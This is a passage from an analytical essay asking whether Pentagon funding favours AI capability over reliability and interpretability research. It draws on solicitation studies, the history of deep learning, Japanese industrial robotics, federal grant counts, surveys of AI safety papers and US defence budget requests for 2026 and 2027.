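Companies do well in open competitions by adapting something they can also sell to civilians, so the Pentagon will still have to ask for the kinds of reliability that only a military needs.

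### Calls for proposals that follow the universities

Widder and colleagues' study of Pentagon solicitations offers some evidence on whether the military leads researchers or follows them. They started with 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website, kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon, and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents. To follow programs over time, they used software to group solicitations whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year. They then read three long-running programs closely: one for multidisciplinary teams, one for individual professors and one for social scientists. The Pentagon labeled all three as basic research.

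These calls reflect academic fashions. In the late 2000s the program for teams emphasized control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. The emphasis shifted to big data and the study of networks around 2012, and later to AI. In 2013, officials revising a social science call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time.

The calls still followed university research, but sometimes more slowly than Widder and colleagues suggest. They cite, for example, a 2024 call for research on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fake examples and another tries to detect them. University researchers had invented these networks ten years earlier, and many in the field had since moved on to other ways of generating images.

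The big defense contractors have also fallen behind similar companies outside defense. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* compares the two groups by their patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. In 1976 the contractors were about 15% ahead. By 2019 they were 15% behind, or 40% behind excluding the contractors' citations of their own patents.

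The "one small problem" argument lets the military influence research trends it didn't start. In 2011, officials asked for research on game theory, complaining that it described "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people with emotions. In 2021, they praised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward, for its success at games such as chess and Go, but doubted how well it would work on practical problems. In both calls, the Pentagon asked researchers to add what the military needed to a method that academics already liked. The military often needs better performance in messy conditions, so this argument may be one of the main ways it pays for reliability.

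The Pentagon's view of deep learning shifted unevenly, from too fragile in 2017 and 2018 to inevitable by about 2020. In a 2020 call, the Pentagon cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, though the cars were still in limited trials, and conceded that tiny disturbances could defeat deep learning. The program for teams, which later issued some of the harshest criticism, had asked for research using deep learning as early as 2017. By that December, Maven's team was using it in a war. Different Pentagon offices evidently held different opinions at the same time.

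Widder and colleagues call their study interpretive, so it can't establish how often the calls lag behind the journals. Somebody could find out by recording, for 50 techniques, the year each first appeared in 1% of AI papers and the year it first appeared in 1% of calls.

The military could have influenced research even if the lag were consistent. If 200 research groups already use a method and the Pentagon pays another 300 to make it work in fog, the Pentagon has changed the field even though it did not originate the method.

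### Deep learning before 2012

Deep learning is the best evidence that a major capability can develop without the military as its main funder, though the military did help early on. The Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s. It was also one of the sponsors that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams thanked in their 1986 paper on backpropagation, which became the standard way to train networks with several layers.

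After neural networks went out of fashion in the 1990s, civilian funding did the most to keep the research going. Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him there, and in 2004 it started a program, which he led, to bring together the few researchers who still believed in the approach. At Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process checks. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a forerunner of those networks at the research laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster.

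In 2012 Hinton and two students won a contest to recognize objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained their network on two graphics processors made for video games. DARPA had published a call for deep learning research in 2009, five years after the Canadian program began.

In the 1980s DARPA invested far more heavily in expert systems. It hoped for systems with 30,000 rules, according to *ARPA and SCI*. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years of work for 475 rules, and at that pace 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA got the fast computers it wanted, but nobody found a practical way to write and manage so many rules. The same money might not have made deep learning arrive much sooner, because the computers of the 1980s were too slow for it and there were no large collections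 of labeled photographs.

The history of deep learning also weakens the idea that military demand is the reason capability comes before reliability. Teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest competed only to make fewer errors. About a year later, a group led by Christian Szegedy at Google reported that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks misidentify it. Researchers with mostly civilian funding had built the capability first and looked for its weaknesses afterward.

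### Robots for Japanese factories

After the Second World War, Japanese companies developed electronics and robots mainly for consumers and factories. According to Hashimoto, Bell Laboratories concentrated on silicon transistors to meet a military order, while Japanese companies concentrated on germanium. A transistor in a television set doesn't have to survive strong radiation or temperatures above 100°C, and parts that could were often too expensive for civilian products. But this choice meant that when Japan began to launch rockets, they often failed because their electronic parts could not withstand the conditions.

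Something similar happened with robots. Kawasaki built Japan's first industrial robots in 1969, under license from the American company Unimation. Japanese manufacturers, short of workers, bought robots eagerly, and by the 1980s Japan had more than half of the world's industrial robots. In 1978 Hiroshi Makino of Yamanashi University, working with a group of companies, built an arm that was stiff vertically but gave way slightly from side to side, so it could quickly push parts into a circuit board even if they were not perfectly lined up.

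A broken robot can stop an assembly line, and the factory bears the cost, so manufacturers had good reason to make their robots reliable. They had less reason to build robots that could perceive their surroundings, because factories put each part in a known position and fenced off the machines, much as DARPA closed its race courses to the public. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki plant killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had gone inside the fence.

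Japan is an imperfect comparison because some of the Pentagon's money presumably helped Japanese factories. Fanuc, one of Japan's leading robot makers, began with automatically controlled machine tools, a technology that MIT had developed with Air Force money. Moretti and colleagues also find that government-funded research in one country leads companies in the same industry abroad to do more research.

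Japan and the United States had different strengths in robotics when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. The first ground robots to enter the damaged reactor buildings, that April, were American PackBots, small tracked machines that DARPA had helped develop and soldiers had used to search caves in Afghanistan and inspect bombs in Iraq. Japanese engineers had built robots for nuclear emergencies after a fatal accident in 1999, but the power companies had not adopted them. Quince, a Japanese rescue robot, followed in June, once engineers had adapted it to the plant.

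Japan evidently had the skill to build such robots, but it had no customer like the US Army, which needed robots for dangerous, rough ground every year and kept buying them between disasters.

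## How much reliability and interpretability research the military pays for

The US Army got rugged ground robots partly by buying them steadily. It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon has funded reliability and interpretability research as steadily, because nobody seems to have published a count of AI grants or papers by both topic and military funder. Some studies track who funds AI research overall, and others count safety research without recording which agency paid for it. These studies and budget documents together allow a few useful comparisons.

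### Federal grants for AI

The most useful count of funders comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, examined 235,692 competitive grants that federal agencies awarded between January 2017 and May 2023. Of these, 19,459 were for AI. Three agencies awarded the most:

| Funder | AI grants | AI's share of the funder's grants |
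|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 8,800 | 13% |
| Navy | 2,300 | 28% |
| National Institutes of Health | 2,000 | 2% |

The Army and Air Force also gave roughly a quarter of their grants to AI, and DARPA gave more than 30%.

One way to compare the priorities of two funders is to divide one's share for a topic by the other's:

relative supply = funder A's share for the topic / funder B's share for the topic

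The ratio for the Navy and the NSF is 28 / 13, or about 2.2, so AI had a little more than twice as much weight in the Navy's grants as in the NSF's. But the NSF is a much larger grant maker and awarded almost four times as many AI grants.

The ratio is inexact because the database's label, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", also covers image processing without AI, and the Navy has many cameras and sonars whose pictures need processing. If a quarter of the Navy's grants with this label didn't involve AI, but all of the NSF's did, the Navy's share would be 21% and the ratio 1.6. The count also gives small and large grants equal weight, and Schoeberl and Dohmen found that military agencies' AI grants to companies were often smaller than their grants to universities. Research contracts, such as the one BAE Systems has under SABER, would probably not be counted.

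### From AI to reliability

Schoeberl and Dohmen left breaking AI down by topic to future research, so nobody can yet use their figures to calculate the relative supply of reliability or interpretability research. They show how much the answer would depend on the comparison chosen.

Suppose 10% of the NSF's AI grants, or 880, were about reliability. (The 10% is invented.) The Navy could match that in three ways.

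| What the Navy would match | Navy reliability grants needed | Share of the Navy's AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| The NSF's share of all grants | 107 | 4.6% |
| The NSF's share of AI grants | 230 | 10% |
| The NSF's number of grants | 880 | 38% |

If the Navy had 200 such grants, reliability would make up almost twice as large a share of its total grant-making as of the NSF's, but a smaller share of its AI research than of the NSF's. The first comparison would favor the Navy because AI makes up a larger share of its grants.

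The second comparison is the fairest test of whether military demand favors capability over reliability, because it shows how a funder spends money it has already committed to AI.

### DARPA's programs and civilian money

Funding figures are available for some individual programs. DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs together received $33.1 million in 2018 and $36.3 million in 2019.

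In 2023 the NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a two-year, $20 million program funded partly by Open Philanthropy. DARPA's two programs received almost twice that amount in 2019 alone. This is some evidence that the military funded more research on these subjects than the main civilian science agency did, and funded it earlier.

It is not very strong evidence, because the NSF also pays for a lot of reliability research through ordinary computer science grants without "safe" in the title. DARPA's programs also paid for test vehicles and large user studies.

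Philanthropic funding has since reached a similar scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, including interpretability. That is more than DARPA's two programs received in all of 2019, before adjusting for inflation.

AI companies may well spend more than either, but they don't publish comparable budgets, and their promises are a poor guide to their spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, then dissolved the team less than a year later. The companies' publications are also hard to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses titles to estimate how much of the output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is safety research. It warns that DeepMind's list of papers is not equivalent to the posts the other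 companies choose for their websites.

### Safety's share of AI papers

Safety research has grown quickly. Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how the field treats racial harm. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 online analysis, classified 55,794 papers from three machine learning conferences in a similar way. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers a much larger body of English-language AI research.

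| Source | Papers covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences (two in 2026) | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

ETO defines safety most broadly but reports the lowest share, probably because it counts all AI articles, including the many that apply existing methods in places like hospitals and farms. The conferences attract more research on the methods themselves. The grant data end in May 2023, just before the fastest growth. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025.

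The two conference studies also divide safety papers by topic. The percentages here are shares of all the papers each study covered.

| Topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (1.1%) | 657 (1.2%) |
| Training models to behave as intended | 398 (0.6%) | 457 (0.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (0.6%) | 286 (0.5%) |
| Resistance to deceptive inputs | 127 (0.2%) | 298 (0.5%) |

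The two studies have very similar findings on interpretability, but they cover many of the same papers and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify them. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025, but fell from 56% to 33% of safety research because research on attacking and constraining language models grew faster.

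Silva's count has six times as many papers on interpretability as on resistance to deceptive inputs, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much researchers study each, because Silva put most work on the robustness of image recognition in a separate class for reliability and does not give that class's size. The same class includes explanations of narrow or deployed models, the kind of research DARPA paid for in its Explainable AI program. The 761 interpretability papers are therefore mostly about how models work inside, and their number is a poor measure of research on the explanations that the military wanted for its analysts.

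ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* reports that American articles on attacks on learning systems and defenses against them fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese articles roughly doubled. American safety articles in general rose by 66% over the same period, according to ETO's *AI safety*. DARPA started its GARD program on deceptive inputs in 2019, but it evidently did not set off a boom in American papers on the subject, though they might have fallen further without it.

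None of these counts separates military funders from others. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* did look at funding, by searching papers for the names of safety organizations and funders on a prepared list. It found links to them in about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. Of these, 120 credited Open Philanthropy and 10 credited the next philanthropic funder. The analysis doesn't report how many papers credited DARPA or the Navy, so the military could have funded some of the other 1,700.

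Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at funders instead of topics. They found that 61% of papers at ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 named a funder. Public agencies and nonprofits funded 51% of all papers, and large technology companies funded 10%. The 51% includes the Pentagon, science agencies and charities, so it doesn't show the military's share.

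### Papers from military laboratories

The Pentagon also employs its own researchers. In *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (2024), Probasco and Toney found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author at a military laboratory, school or hospital, or at a research center that works mainly for the Pentagon. They identified the authors' institutions by hand for 100,158 of the papers. About 31% of those had a coauthor from outside these military institutions and research centers, usually at a university.

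This collection is large, but there is little to learn about AI from it. Probasco and Toney did not divide the papers by subject, so a paper on burns counts as much as one on target recognition, and military medicine produced more of the papers than the Army's or the Navy's other institutions did.

Probasco and Toney also left out papers that the Pentagon only paid for. More than half of the Pentagon's basic research money goes to universities, so this omits much of the research that would show the military's influence as a funder. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's paper on A*, for example, would not count if it appeared today, because all three worked at SRI. Probasco and Toney had a good reason to leave these papers out, because their database has only limited information about funding.

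### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026 and 2027

Budgets are more recent than the grant data, but they mix money that Congress has provided with money the Pentagon only hopes to get.

| Purpose | Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, mostly drones | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| "Cybersecurity and autonomy" | 2026, extra request in June | $5.1 billion | Requested |
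| Wider access to the Maven Smart System | 2027 | More than $1.5 billion | Requested |
| Test ranges, laboratories and other support | 2026 | $12.0 billion | Provided |
| Test ranges, laboratories and other support | 2027 | $13.6 billion | Requested |
| Operational testing account | 2026 | About $340 million | Provided |
| Operational testing account | 2027 | $112 million | Requested |
| DARPA's assurance programs together | 2026 and 2027 | No total available | |

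In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon asks for more than 13 times as much money to expand access to Maven as it does for the operational testing account, which covers every kind of weapon. This comparison understates spending on testing, because the armed services pay for most of their tests from other accounts. Funding for the broader category of ranges, laboratories and support would grow by 13%, but its share of the research and development budget would fall from 5.7% to 4.0% because the rest of that budget would grow much faster.

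The $5.1 billion figure comes from *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he wants Congress to set aside money for such software. He points out that the White House gave no detail on which capabilities the money would buy. If the Pentagon spent 1% of it on making autonomous systems reliable, that would be $51 million, about as much as DARPA requested for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy together in 2020.

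DARPA has no single budget line for assurance, so calculating a total for 2026 or 2027 would mean picking out programs such as SABER and CLARA and deciding how much of each to count. The agency's priorities are easier to follow in the earlier programs. DARPA asked for more money for both Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, but under its 2020 request their combined share of their budget project would have fallen from 48% in 2018 to 32%, a drop of one third.

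### Which errors matter most

Many authors don't name their funders, and researchers employed by a company or laboratory may see no reason to thank their employer. These omissions affect the total number of papers counted more than the share on each topic. Suppose the Navy paid for 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on reliability, and half the authors on each topic didn't mention the funding. A count would find 500 papers, 50 of them on reliability, so the share would still be 10%.

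Secrecy can be a bigger problem because it may affect one topic more than another. If the Navy classified 40 of the 100 reliability papers and none of the others, a public count would include only 60 reliability papers out of 960, and their share would fall to 6.3%. This is plausible because a paper on a new way to recognize ships would reveal little about the fleet, while one on when the Navy's own detector fails would be very useful to an enemy. The Pentagon has not published its tests of Maven's algorithms, for example. Public data could therefore make the military look less interested in reliability than it is.

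Topic labels also make this research hard to count. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found the terms "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" spread widely across AI research, while "interpretability" appeared in fewer, more specialized areas. A search for "interpretability" therefore finds something like a field, whereas a search for "reliability" brings in many papers that use the word only in passing and can miss a paper on driving in fog that never mentions it.

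Careful classifiers disagree about which papers count as safety research. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety under a broader definition, Silva counted only 27% as safety and 31% as reliability, and put most of the rest in general machine learning. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which counts safety papers by method, lists 131 papers for a single technique for resisting deceptive inputs, more than Silva's whole category for that subject. ETO's 2% is also a rough estimate, because ETO trained its classifier with labeling rules that had to be right at least 74% of the time, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*.

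The same difficulty affects lists of military programs. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) discusses GARD along with a DARPA program on systems that can judge their own competence and research on systems that keep learning after their initial training. All of these bear on reliability, and including or excluding them could easily double or halve the total.

A lot of reliability work is not labeled as such in budgets. For example, no budget line recorded the cost of the software that restarted Stanley's failed programs. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the Pentagon's research office was working on verification and robustness within its larger efforts on AI and autonomy. The military also buys much of its software outside the research budget. Lackey says that commands pay for most of their planning tools from operations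 and maintenance accounts, where the tools compete with training and repairs for money. Any testing included in the price of a tool is paid for from the same accounts and not listed separately.

Secrecy and hidden engineering both lead outsiders to underestimate military spending on reliability. But much of the military's spending on capabilities is hidden too, so correcting both estimates might not change the ratio between them.

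### Estimates by capability

| Capability | Best available estimate | Comparison | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of all kinds | The Navy's share is about 2.2 times the NSF's | Shares of grants, 2017 to May 2023 | Fairly high, despite a loose label |
| Reliability of learned systems | DARPA probably spent more on special programs, with $17.5 million for Assured Autonomy in 2019 alone | The NSF's $20 million over two years from 2023 | Low, and no data on shares |
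| Explanations for users | $18.8 million for Explainable AI in 2019 | No civilian total available | High for the amount, but no data on relative supply |
| Understanding models' internal workings | Companies and philanthropy probably pay for more than the military does | Who publishes the research, and whom it credits | Moderate, and no count of military funding |
| Resistance to deceptive inputs | American articles down 9%, from all funders | 2019 and 2024 | Low, and no data on military funding |
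| Independent operational testing | Down by two-thirds in the 2027 request | The Pentagon's own 2026 budget | High for the request |

These estimates don't support a general claim that the military underfunds reliability research compared with civilian science agencies. For special programs, the little evidence available suggests the opposite. The case that the military underfunds research is stronger for independent testing, compared with the Pentagon's own earlier budget, and for research on how models work internally, compared with funding from companies and philanthropy.

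Somebody could fill the largest gap with fairly little work by reading the grants. In a random sample of 400 AI grants from the Navy and 400 from the NSF, a finding that 10% of an agency's grants were about reliability would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Samples of that size would reveal a large difference between the agencies but not a small one. If the measured shares were 10% for the Navy and 8% for the NSF, the true ratio of the Navy's share to the NSF's could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9. A language model could instead classify all 11,100 of the two agencies' AI grants, a much smaller job than Silva's. The researchers would still have to decide beforehand what counts as reliability and check a sample by hand to see how often the model was wrong.
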